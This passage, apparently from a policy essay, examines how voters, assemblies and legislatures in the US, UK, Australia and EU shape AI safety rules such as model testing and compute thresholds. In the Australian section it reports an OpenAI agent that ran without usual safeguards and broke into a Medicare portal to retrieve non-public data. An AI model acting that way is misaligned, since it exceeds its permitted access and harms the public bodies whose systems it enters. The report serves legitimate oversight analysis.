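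Brennan adds that people reason badly about values as well as facts. He points to university students who can't grasp the basic issues in political philosophy even when their grades depend on it. He also thinks voters can't choose sensibly between goals such as economic growth and environmental protection without knowing how much of one they would lose by pursuing the other.

Some democrats reply that errors cancel out in a large electorate, but a modest bias among uninformed voters can outweigh the informed ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters know which option is better and the other 900 guess. If the guesses divide evenly, the better option wins by 550 votes to 450. If 56% of the guessers choose the wrong option, the better one loses by 504 to 496. A well-funded campaign could plausibly create a bias of that size, so the reply offers little reassurance on a technical subject that most voters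 have just encountered.

Leaving the decision to elected politicians doesn't avoid these problems, because the same voters, exposed to the same advertising, choose the politicians who appoint the experts. Understanding difficult theories, as Brennan's students had to, is also different from knowing whether you would wait a month for a new model in return for a lower risk of attack. And Dahl repeats John Stuart Mill's warning that people's interests are secure only when they can defend those interests themselves. Even well-informed officials might give too little weight to dangers that fall mainly on others.

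Voters' ignorance also depends on their situation. Downs's voter doesn't study policy because her vote hardly matters, but in an assembly each member's vote matters more. Fishkin and Mansbridge treat it as an empirical question whether citizens are incompetent or merely lack a setting that motivates them to learn. The sceptics' case seems strongest against having the whole electorate pick a computation threshold. It is weaker against a public vote on whether developers should have to test their models at all, and weaker still against an assembly that has weeks to study the question.

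### People who were not in the room

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who supports deliberation, argues in Fishkin and Mansbridge's collection that even a well-informed assembly may lack the authority to decide for everyone else. Advocates want an assembly to mirror the population and also to act as a filter that improves its opinions, but Lafont thinks these aims conflict.

If a citizens' panel should have power because it makes better decisions, there is no obvious reason to restrict its membership to a cross-section of citizens. A panel with more experts, or with some foreigners, might decide better. This justification would also make it hard to explain why uninformed citizens should keep their votes in general elections.

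If a citizens' assembly's power is justified by its resemblance to the public, deliberation becomes a problem. Members start out with the same views as everyone else, but many change their minds after days of hearing evidence. Suppose 60% of the public opposes a strict testing rule, and an assembly that began with the same division ends up supporting it by 90 votes to 60. The assembly can no longer claim to speak for the public as it is. A citizen who didn't take part also can't assume that she would have joined the 90, since the 60 heard the same evidence and disagreed.

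One reply is that parliaments also bind people who disagree with them. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and they have no such power over the members of an assembly. A government could instead put the assembly's proposal to a referendum, which would give everyone a say. Lafont notes that this creates a problem for advocates of assemblies, because voters who haven't followed the discussion may rely on the uninformed opinions that the assembly was supposed to improve. Good reporting would help, but in *Deliberative Systems*, Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors warn that the media have little commercial reason to explain how an assembly reached its conclusions.

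Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people may resist AI governance that performs well if they don't recognise the rule-makers' right to decide. He wants the rules to come from institutions the public already accepts, with reasons people can understand and a way to challenge decisions. This supports giving citizens a visible role, but people might be less willing to recognise the authority of a new assembly than that of an unpopular parliament.

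Lafont would use assemblies to start public debate rather than settle it. If an assembly disagrees with majority opinion, campaigners can use its verdict to ask the majority to reconsider. If the assembly and the majority agree but the government does something else, voters have reason to ask who is blocking their choice. This could expose a testing rule that developers had quietly weakened. An assembly would be harder to use this way for a threshold that most people have never heard of, because there may be no majority opinion to compare with its verdict.

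## What voters want from AI safety policy, and whether elections deliver it

Few people have an opinion about computation thresholds, but most will tell a pollster whether governments should regulate AI and what the rules should achieve. Elections can turn these broad wishes into policy if voters care enough to base their votes on them and the winners then act.

### Safety ahead of innovation

Survey respondents can support AI regulation without giving anything up, so researchers learn more by making them choose between policies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did this with a conjoint experiment, in which participants compare pairs of hypothetical options whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each proposed regulation aimed to strengthen either people's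 safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Every participant compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

Because the proposals' features varied randomly, the researchers could isolate the effect of one feature by comparing how often people chose proposals with and without it. Participants chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. When a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, people must have chosen safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

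The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much, and countries differed on them. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred rules made by governments, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards technology firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

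People with a good education, a high income and a managerial or professional job had a weaker preference for putting safety first than everyone else, and a stronger preference for government authority over firms' authority. Lundgren and Tallberg describe this comparison as exploratory, but it matters for delegation because specialist bodies hire from this group. An insulated agency might be less cautious than the public wants even if no developer lobbied it. Sunstein would probably say that educated people are less prone to exaggerated fears. They may also expect to gain more from AI.

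None of the proposals in the experiment included a drawback, such as a delay to a useful product, and none concerned tests of frontier models before release. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which argues for stronger regulation, reports a survey on such tests. Pollsters questioned 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, using online panels that people volunteer to join. Seventy-one per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it, with the same level of support among Democrats and Republicans. When asked to choose whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, 65% chose required and 22% chose voluntary.

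Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on the question. In one question, 78% of respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The question described the standards as preventing AI from helping to create biological weapons or escaping human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Neither option suited people who thought voluntary testing was enough. Federal national-security testing, which is closer to what the American government does, had 59% support. On a separate question, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but the question didn't say how it would work, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

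Some of the largest swings in support are consistent with stable preferences. A temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's won 63% support when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would give both answers without changing her mind. Support for banning local data centers, the large computing facilities that AI runs on, likewise fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safety rules. The 12-point gap between support for "mandatory safety testing" and for "national-security testing" is harder to explain by how voters rank policies, since testers would do much of the same work under either name.

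### Opinions and guesses

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers don't reflect real opinions. People interviewed more than once often gave different answers to the same policy question, almost at random. This seems likely to happen with AI too. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They asked how systems such as ChatGPT work, offering three possible answers and a chance to earn money for choosing correctly. Of the 3,304 people in the control group, 24% chose the right answer, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

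But people can want safe aircraft without understanding lift. A better test of whether they mean it is whether they give the same answers after hearing an argument and after time has passed, and the same researchers have some evidence on both. They showed most participants an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced version of an invented politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the control group, which read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

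The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Even the optimistic statement, which argued directly against worrying, left a majority in favour of intervention. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. This suggests that the overall level of demand is fairly stable, but it doesn't fully answer Converse, because individuals could be changing their minds in opposite directions while the average stays the same.

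Public opinion is much less settled on particulars. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which American voters heard arguments for both national and international regulation and preferred international rules by 41% to 24%. The 2025 conjoint experiment found no such preference, but the wording differed, so people's views may not have changed. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that Germans' support for legal rules in 2023 depended strongly on their party preference and whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. But in the conjoint experiment, left-right ideology made no difference to which designs people preferred.

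Many people trust neither government nor industry to regulate technology well. Dreksler and colleagues report that 60% of people in a British survey of September 2023 thought their government was doing too little to regulate AI. But in another survey, 68% of British adults had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively. In the US, 82% of voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate their own industry, and 63% of the public thought that government regulators understood new technology too poorly to regulate it.

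A politician could fairly conclude from these surveys that most voters want compulsory safety rules and don't want AI companies to write them. None of the surveys shows how long a delay voters would accept for a given reduction in risk, though an official setting a testing threshold has to make that judgment.

### How AI could matter to 1% of voters and to 56%

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first American national elections in which AI was a prominent subject. Estimates of how much it mattered to voters differ by a factor of more than 50.

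The low estimate comes from a New York Times and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in September. El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos* reports that 11 respondents named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote. The poll may have come slightly too early, since warnings from researchers and AI executives were making AI safety a major political subject that same week. It also had no question about AI safety, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026).

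However, other pollsters got similar results before and after. In May, 1% of likely voters in competitive congressional districts said AI should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026). In a July poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who said AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%.

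Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports the high estimate, from an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the middle estimate, with 44% of registered voters saying AI was very important to their vote. The estimates rise as the questions become less restrictive.

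| What voters could answer | Poll | Share choosing AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| One issue that matters most to their vote | New York Times and Siena, September | under 1% |
| One issue that matters most for the country | Puck, July | 2% |
| Two issues that matter most for the country | Puck, July | 4% |
| Any number of "very important" issues | Pew Research Center, October | 44% |
| "Crucial" or "major" factor, without ranking | NBC News exit poll, November | 56% |

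With 44% of voters calling it very important, AI ranks 11th among the 16 issues on Pew's list, behind abortion and gun policy. The percentages for all 16 add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. If voters had each picked their top issue at random from those eight, AI would have come first for roughly 5% of them. The actual figure was 1% or 2%, which suggests that AI was usually well down the list even for people who considered it very important.

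Voters also express concern about data centers through other issues, such as the cost of living. A voter whose electricity bill rises after a developer builds a data center nearby might vote against the governor who approved it. She would probably name the cost of living as her top issue, but also truthfully call data centers crucial in an exit poll. Lori Lodes, who runs the environmental group Climate Power, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the issue "really defined affordability for folks".

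A very small group can still decide a close race. If 1% of voters switch from one party to the other because of AI, the gap between the parties changes by two percentage points. But 11 people are far too few to show which party these voters would leave, or whether they are thinking about water supplies or biological weapons.

The 56% figure has the opposite weakness, because a factor can be "major" without changing anyone's vote. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers may call them a major factor and still vote as she always has. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of data centers backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one built in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

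### Did AI change any votes?

AI probably helped the Democrats somewhat in the midterms, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults. Of those who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Opposing data centers may have led people to favour Democrats, or the reverse, since people often adopt the positions of candidates they already like.

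Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it went to press were AI "boosters", according to its own ratings of members' votes and statements. Whether this is strong evidence that voters turned against boosters depends on how many of the winners were boosters too. If 87% of all House Republicans had that rating, the losers would be no different from the rest.

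Voters' views of the parties on AI also changed quickly. In the September poll, 42% trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. Only 82% gave an answer, compared with 97% on immigration, which El País takes as a sign that the parties had not yet established their positions. Five weeks later, the same pollsters found Democrats ahead on AI by at least eight points, judging by the range of leads in Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*. Some of that change may be a response to the campaign, but Democrats led on nearly everything in October, so voters may have extended a general preference to a subject they had thought little about.

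### What happens when politicians take up AI

Battiston and colleagues have evidence that more campaigning about AI can reduce the public's control over policy, even if low attention is why the public has little control. Participants read one of the invented statements or nothing, and the researchers then asked whether they would sign an online petition about AI and automation. They could choose a petition that favoured the technology, one that favoured protecting workers from it, or one that combined the two.

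In the control group, 45% were willing to sign something. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one had no significant effect. The authors conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act, and that this helps explain why parties had avoided the subject.

The study's conclusion is broader than its result. Reassuring or even-handed statements made people slightly less active, and alarming ones didn't make them more active. The statements were about jobs, came from no real party and asked nobody to vote. Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. The study is a discussion paper that had not been peer reviewed when it came out. Its data also predate the 2026 campaign, in which many candidates attacked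 data centers and won. Those candidates pointed to a specific building, opponent and electricity bill, which gave voters much more to respond to than a general statement about the future of work.

Voters might also focus on something other than safety. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable, did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to mobilise, and they recommend campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic ones.

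Public concern about chatbots and jobs could lead to rules on catastrophic risks if politicians responded with a general AI law. But they could equally respond with only what people asked for. Age checks would satisfy parents who are angry about chatbots, and retraining or compensation would satisfy workers who fear for their jobs. None of these policies would require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

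### Voting against a building

Data centers are the clearest case of voters focusing on something other than AI safety. In November, local voters sided against data-center development in 40 of 41 ballot contests, and 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll said they would oppose a data center in their own community. Some campaigners for stricter AI rules treat these results as evidence that voters oppose AI itself.

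The reasons people give offer limited support for this reading. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) lists the main concerns in the September poll as water use and the environment (32%), local communities and resources (21%), and a general distrust or dislike of AI (18%). According to Infobae, the 18% is a share of the opponents, who made up 61% of voters, so about 11% of voters opposed data centers mainly because they distrusted or disliked AI. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo published, 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry, and one person wanted the technology "proven safe" before companies deployed it widely.

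Voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are also more likely to oppose data centers, according to CBS News, so opinions on the two aren't entirely separate. The AI Policy Institute infers from its own survey that people object mainly to data centers without rules. But the rules in its question covered transparency, security and worker retraining as well as extreme risks, so a respondent might have changed her answer because of the retraining alone.

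Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a post-election discussion that voters felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, but weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. Mills reports that Mamo was wary of treating local opposition to data centers as a national mandate. Voters who feel that loss of control might welcome strict model testing if somebody proposed it, but they haven't voted for it.

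Few candidates gave voters the chance to vote on AI safety policy. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and beat him. Husted had responded to discontent over data centers with a bill to stop households from paying for their grid connections, but it failed. Newsweek found that Republican and Democratic members of Congress held similar average positions on AI safety. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and Democrats averaged 1.97. A voter who wanted stricter testing could therefore tell very little about a candidate's position from their party.

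Restricting data centers is also a poor substitute for testing models. A developer that can't build in Ohio can train the same model in another state or country without testing it any more thoroughly. And even a strict testing law wouldn't stop a developer from overloading the local grid. People who want both kinds of protection need two policies, but the 2026 campaign was almost entirely about data centers.

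### From majority opinion to policy

Even a clear majority often doesn't get the policy it wants. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, immigration and health care. They found that state law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

State decisions on yes-or-no policies matched majority opinion only about half the time. Legislators didn't necessarily ignore the public, since states where more people supported a policy were considerably more likely to have it. But many states lacked policies that most of their residents wanted, partly because party and ideology also influenced legislators. Policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues.

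Lax and Phillips's finding gives little reason to expect that majority support for compulsory testing of AI models will lead to compulsory testing. By the AI Policy Institute's figures, three times as many voters want required review as want voluntary review, yet the American scheme is voluntary. Lundgren and Tallberg also judge the American approach to be the furthest from what people in their survey wanted. Most of the policies Lax and Phillips studied were more familiar to voters than model testing is, so policy on testing should, if anything, be less likely to match majority opinion. However, their study covers states rather than the federal government. It also can't be extended to decisions such as where to set a threshold, because the public has no majority opinion on them.

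Voters may also reward the wrong actions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. This gives governments a poor incentive, since Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced later damage by about $15.

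AI safety policy is almost all preparedness. If no major AI-enabled attack happens during a government's term, voters learn little about whether its policy worked, so a government that halved the risk of one would get almost no credit. If an attack did happen, every voter would see how generously the government compensated the victims. A president who wanted to be re-elected might sensibly put more effort into preparing the compensation than into preventing the attack.

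The comparison with natural disasters isn't exact. Relief money goes directly to people who remember receiving it, and floods are common enough for politicians to learn what voters reward. The data-center votes also show that people will sometimes act before any harm reaches them, since many opposed data centers that hadn't been built yet. But those voters could picture the harm and had heard from towns that already had a data center, whereas voters have no similar experience to draw on for a catastrophe caused by AI.

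Politicians can also respond to voters before an election if they expect to lose votes. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers. After the advocacy group Public Citizen discovered that the state was still issuing some, the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.

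This is close to how McCubbins and Schwartz expected fire-alarm oversight to work. Public Citizen could check whether Texas was still issuing permits, but no outside group can check how officials apply a classified testing threshold.

### What the midterms had changed by December

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, but the new members don't take their seats until January 2027. Until then, the election can change only what politicians promise and expect. Some Democrats called for hearings on AI or new restrictions, according to the libertarian Cato Institute. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local votes as a reason for a national ban on data centers. Such a ban would go much further than most of the measures voters approved, and it wouldn't require anyone to test an AI model.

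The 10 November bill, which would require developers to submit their most capable models to the NSA, is closer to what the surveys suggest people want. Its sponsor can cite majorities in both parties that support required review, but he would have trouble showing that the election created them, because they already existed in June.

The president opposes strict rules and could veto any such bill. The incoming majority can hold hearings and attach conditions to budgets, but it would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The Cato Institute expects the White House, which favours self-regulation, to resist broad regulation, and thinks agreement is more likely on narrower subjects such as privacy and children's safety online.

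The executive showed little sign of changing course. Talking Points Memo reports that within days of the election, President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centers abroad. The threat was meant to keep construction in the US and did nothing to make testing compulsory. The reported changes at the government's testing center, whose staff now had to keep a White House office informed, increased the president's control over evaluations, not Congress's.

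State policy may change sooner. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. A governor can affect permits and tax breaks almost immediately, so voters who opposed data centers have a good chance of getting some of what they wanted, and will know within a year or two whether they did.

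### A British election with a promise in it

The UK's general election of July 2024 is a more direct test, because the winning party had made a specific promise about frontier AI. Labour's manifesto said it would introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons, so it faced neither a hostile legislature nor a president with a veto. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, ministers said they would seek to establish appropriate requirements for those developers.

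By the end of 2025, the government had not introduced a bill to do so. AISI, the obvious body to carry out compulsory tests, still relies on developers' consent. Ministers may have had good reasons to wait, such as a fast-changing technology or a wish to stay close to American policy. But the delay did them little harm with voters, most of whom had probably never heard of the promise. A manifesto gives a government permission to act, but inaction hurts the government politically only if voters or organised groups remember the promise.

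## What legislatures have been able to see and change

Legislative committees can remind ministers between elections of a promise like Labour's, even if voters forget it. How much this achieves depends on what officials and developers must report, who can demand more, what happens when someone refuses, and whether anyone acts on the answers. British, Australian, European and American legislators have all taken up AI safety, but their powers differ greatly.

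### Britain's institute and the models it couldn't test

No act of Parliament sets out AISI's duties or what it must report to MPs. Ministers answer for the institute and largely choose what to disclose. The government announced the institute's change of name on 14 February 2025, and a minister explained it to Parliament ten days later (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister said that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work didn't centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Rost, however, counts the episode as a change of mandate. Members could ask about the change but had no vote on it.

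Ministers volunteer some awkward information. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement as AI minister, Narayan (2026) told MPs about several incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had gone beyond what their operators intended. AISI had reported one of the incidents itself, which suggests that it was not trying to hide its mistakes, although no law required it to report them.

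MPs have known since 2024 that developers sometimes refuse to let the institute test their models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, though such testing was supposed to be a focus of its work. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers had agreed to submit new models. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, the committee urged the next government to name any developer that failed to do so. But a select committee can't make a government publish names, and this was the committee's last substantive report before the 2024 election.

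By September 2026, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. In a published letter, AISI confirmed part of this, saying that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

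On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* relays a Telegraph report that Washington reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. So the voluntary system failed for a time, and a minister's diplomacy seems to have repaired it, with no obvious contribution from Parliament. Outsiders can't tell whether testing during that time would have found anything dangerous. Narayan cautioned against treating any such outcome as permanent.

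### What the developers told MPs

The next day, MPs questioned the developers. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes the order of the hearing. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had made them leave, and the committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials gave evidence last. This is a sensible way for people without technical training to question experts, because former employees can identify the weak points in a company's answers.

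The representatives also had to explain what they would do if AISI or the security services warned them about a model. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon promised to investigate at once and mentioned halting deployment or training as options. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic promised to withdraw a model if an agency produced convincing evidence of danger. Both added that a company can't always switch off a model someone else hosts. In both cases, the company would decide whether the evidence was good enough.

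LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon also pointed out that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. This is evidence that a developer will sometimes stop itself, but much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if AISI objected to a model the company considered safe.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report five weeks later. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models, require incident reports or stop a release. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and prohibit deployment.

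They also propose that ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide what risks society should accept, while AISI supplies the evidence and the regulator enforces their decisions. This resembles Christiano's split between aims and means, except that ministers would choose the aims. At present, developers do much of this themselves, applying different safety thresholds and judging whether their own systems meet them.

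### Whether ministers have moved

British governments conventionally have two months to reply to a select committee, so the lack of a reply by early December does not imply a refusal. Other parliamentarians had made similar requests earlier. In June, one peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in complaining that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

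Ministers once had similar plans. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a bill that would have made developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turned the UK's AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. In November 2026 the committee found that there was still no legislative framework for frontier AI.

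Ministers have since offered a narrower measure. They plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objects that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She adds that reporting duties might fall only on operators of essential services harmed by an AI system. A hospital attacked by a rogue AI agent would then have to report the incident, but the company that built the agent would not.

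The bill has given peers a chance to change the law as well as ask questions. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments connected with statutory powers for AISI, and the government was resisting a separate proposal from Lord Birt for a single cyber regulator. If Parliament gave AISI a legal right to examine models, a developer that refused would be breaking the law, which hearings alone cannot achieve. A British statute might still not help much against a developer whose own government had told it to refuse.

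IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, later told senior MPs he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents, and hopes other countries will agree to this at a summit in November 2027. Because its members are ministers, the Cabinet committee won't help MPs see what ministers are doing, though it may well get more done than a parliamentary one.

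### Australia and the late email

Australian legislators had a specific failure to investigate after an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, which ran without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

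The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach 92 days after it happened.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI told the Australian government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From then until the prime minister's office and the institute knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

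OpenAI sent its notification to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the notification almost 36 hours later. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government was responsible for the last nine days.

A joint committee of the Australian parliament called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI declined, and the company sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who began with an apology in Sydney on 6 October. Altman would have attracted far more coverage, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The committee probably lost more publicity than information through his absence, since Kwon was senior enough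 to answer for the company. But his absence also showed that legislators have little practical power over a witness who stays abroad.

Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but accepted that it should have reported sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports him saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical staff instead of ministers. OpenAI had since reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

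Under the fire-alarm theory, legislatures rely on affected people to complain. Here the people affected hadn't noticed anything, and the company responsible raised the alarm after reviewing its own agents' past behaviour. OpenAI told the committee that it would support mandatory reporting. A duty to report would have helped with the 29 days, but not with the 54 before them. Suppose agents cause 100 breaches, and developers discover 50 and report 40. If developers fully obeyed a reporting law, governments would hear about 10 more, and 50 would remain unknown. To find those, the law would also need to make developers monitor their agents, or let outsiders examine the agents' logs.

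### What the Australian inquiry changed

On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister an open letter with early recommendations. Four weeks later his government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and require frontier developers to accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, says the government presented its measures as aligned with the letter.

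The committee deserves only part of the credit. The prime minister had complained directly to Altman, set up a task force and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. A scandal about a popular public service gave him reason to act even without a hearing. By contrast, the Australian Government (2026) did not answer a Senate committee's November 2024 report on AI until 1 April 2026. Public attention probably explains much of the difference between 16 months and four weeks, although a short letter is also easier to answer than a full report.

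The letter's independence is also disputed. Senator David Pocock, an independent member of the committee, complained that an adviser in the prime minister's office had checked and marked up a copy before it went out. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the Australian Associated Press saw the markings, which included suggestions and the word "fine" beside some passages. The committee's leaders, one from the government and one from the opposition, insisted that it was working independently. The markings establish that the executive saw the advice in advance, but not that it changed the advice, and part of Pocock's complaint was that the chair had no time to consider changes. Still, the four weeks' agreement between the government and its overseers is less impressive if the government had helped to edit the recommendations.

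On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of correspondence that ministers had reason to keep private. Without those pages, the public would have had trouble distinguishing the government's nine-day delay from OpenAI's much longer one. The full rapid review stayed secret. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that ministers published its 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, while the prime minister suggested that national security prevented the release of the rest. That may be true, since the review concerns weaknesses in government computer systems, but outsiders can't check whether the recommendations follow from the findings.

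None of this is law yet. The government plans to legislate in 2027 but hasn't detailed the penalties, and it isn't clear whether the original breach broke any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including a standing parliamentary committee on AI. An earlier committee had already asked for a permanent committee to monitor how the public service adopts AI, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. A temporary committee can investigate an incident well, but it won't be there in 2028 to ask how often the new regulator has used its powers.

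### How the European Parliament could block a new threshold

European legislators have the firmest formal hold on a technical rule. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations by a delegated act, which is a measure that amends or supplements details of a law without going through the full legislative process. It is supposed to use the power to keep the threshold up to date as algorithms and hardware improve. The procedure works as follows:

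1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states, and normally publishes a draft for comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council of member governments at the same time.
3. Each has three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three.
4. The Parliament objects by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority, which takes population into account.
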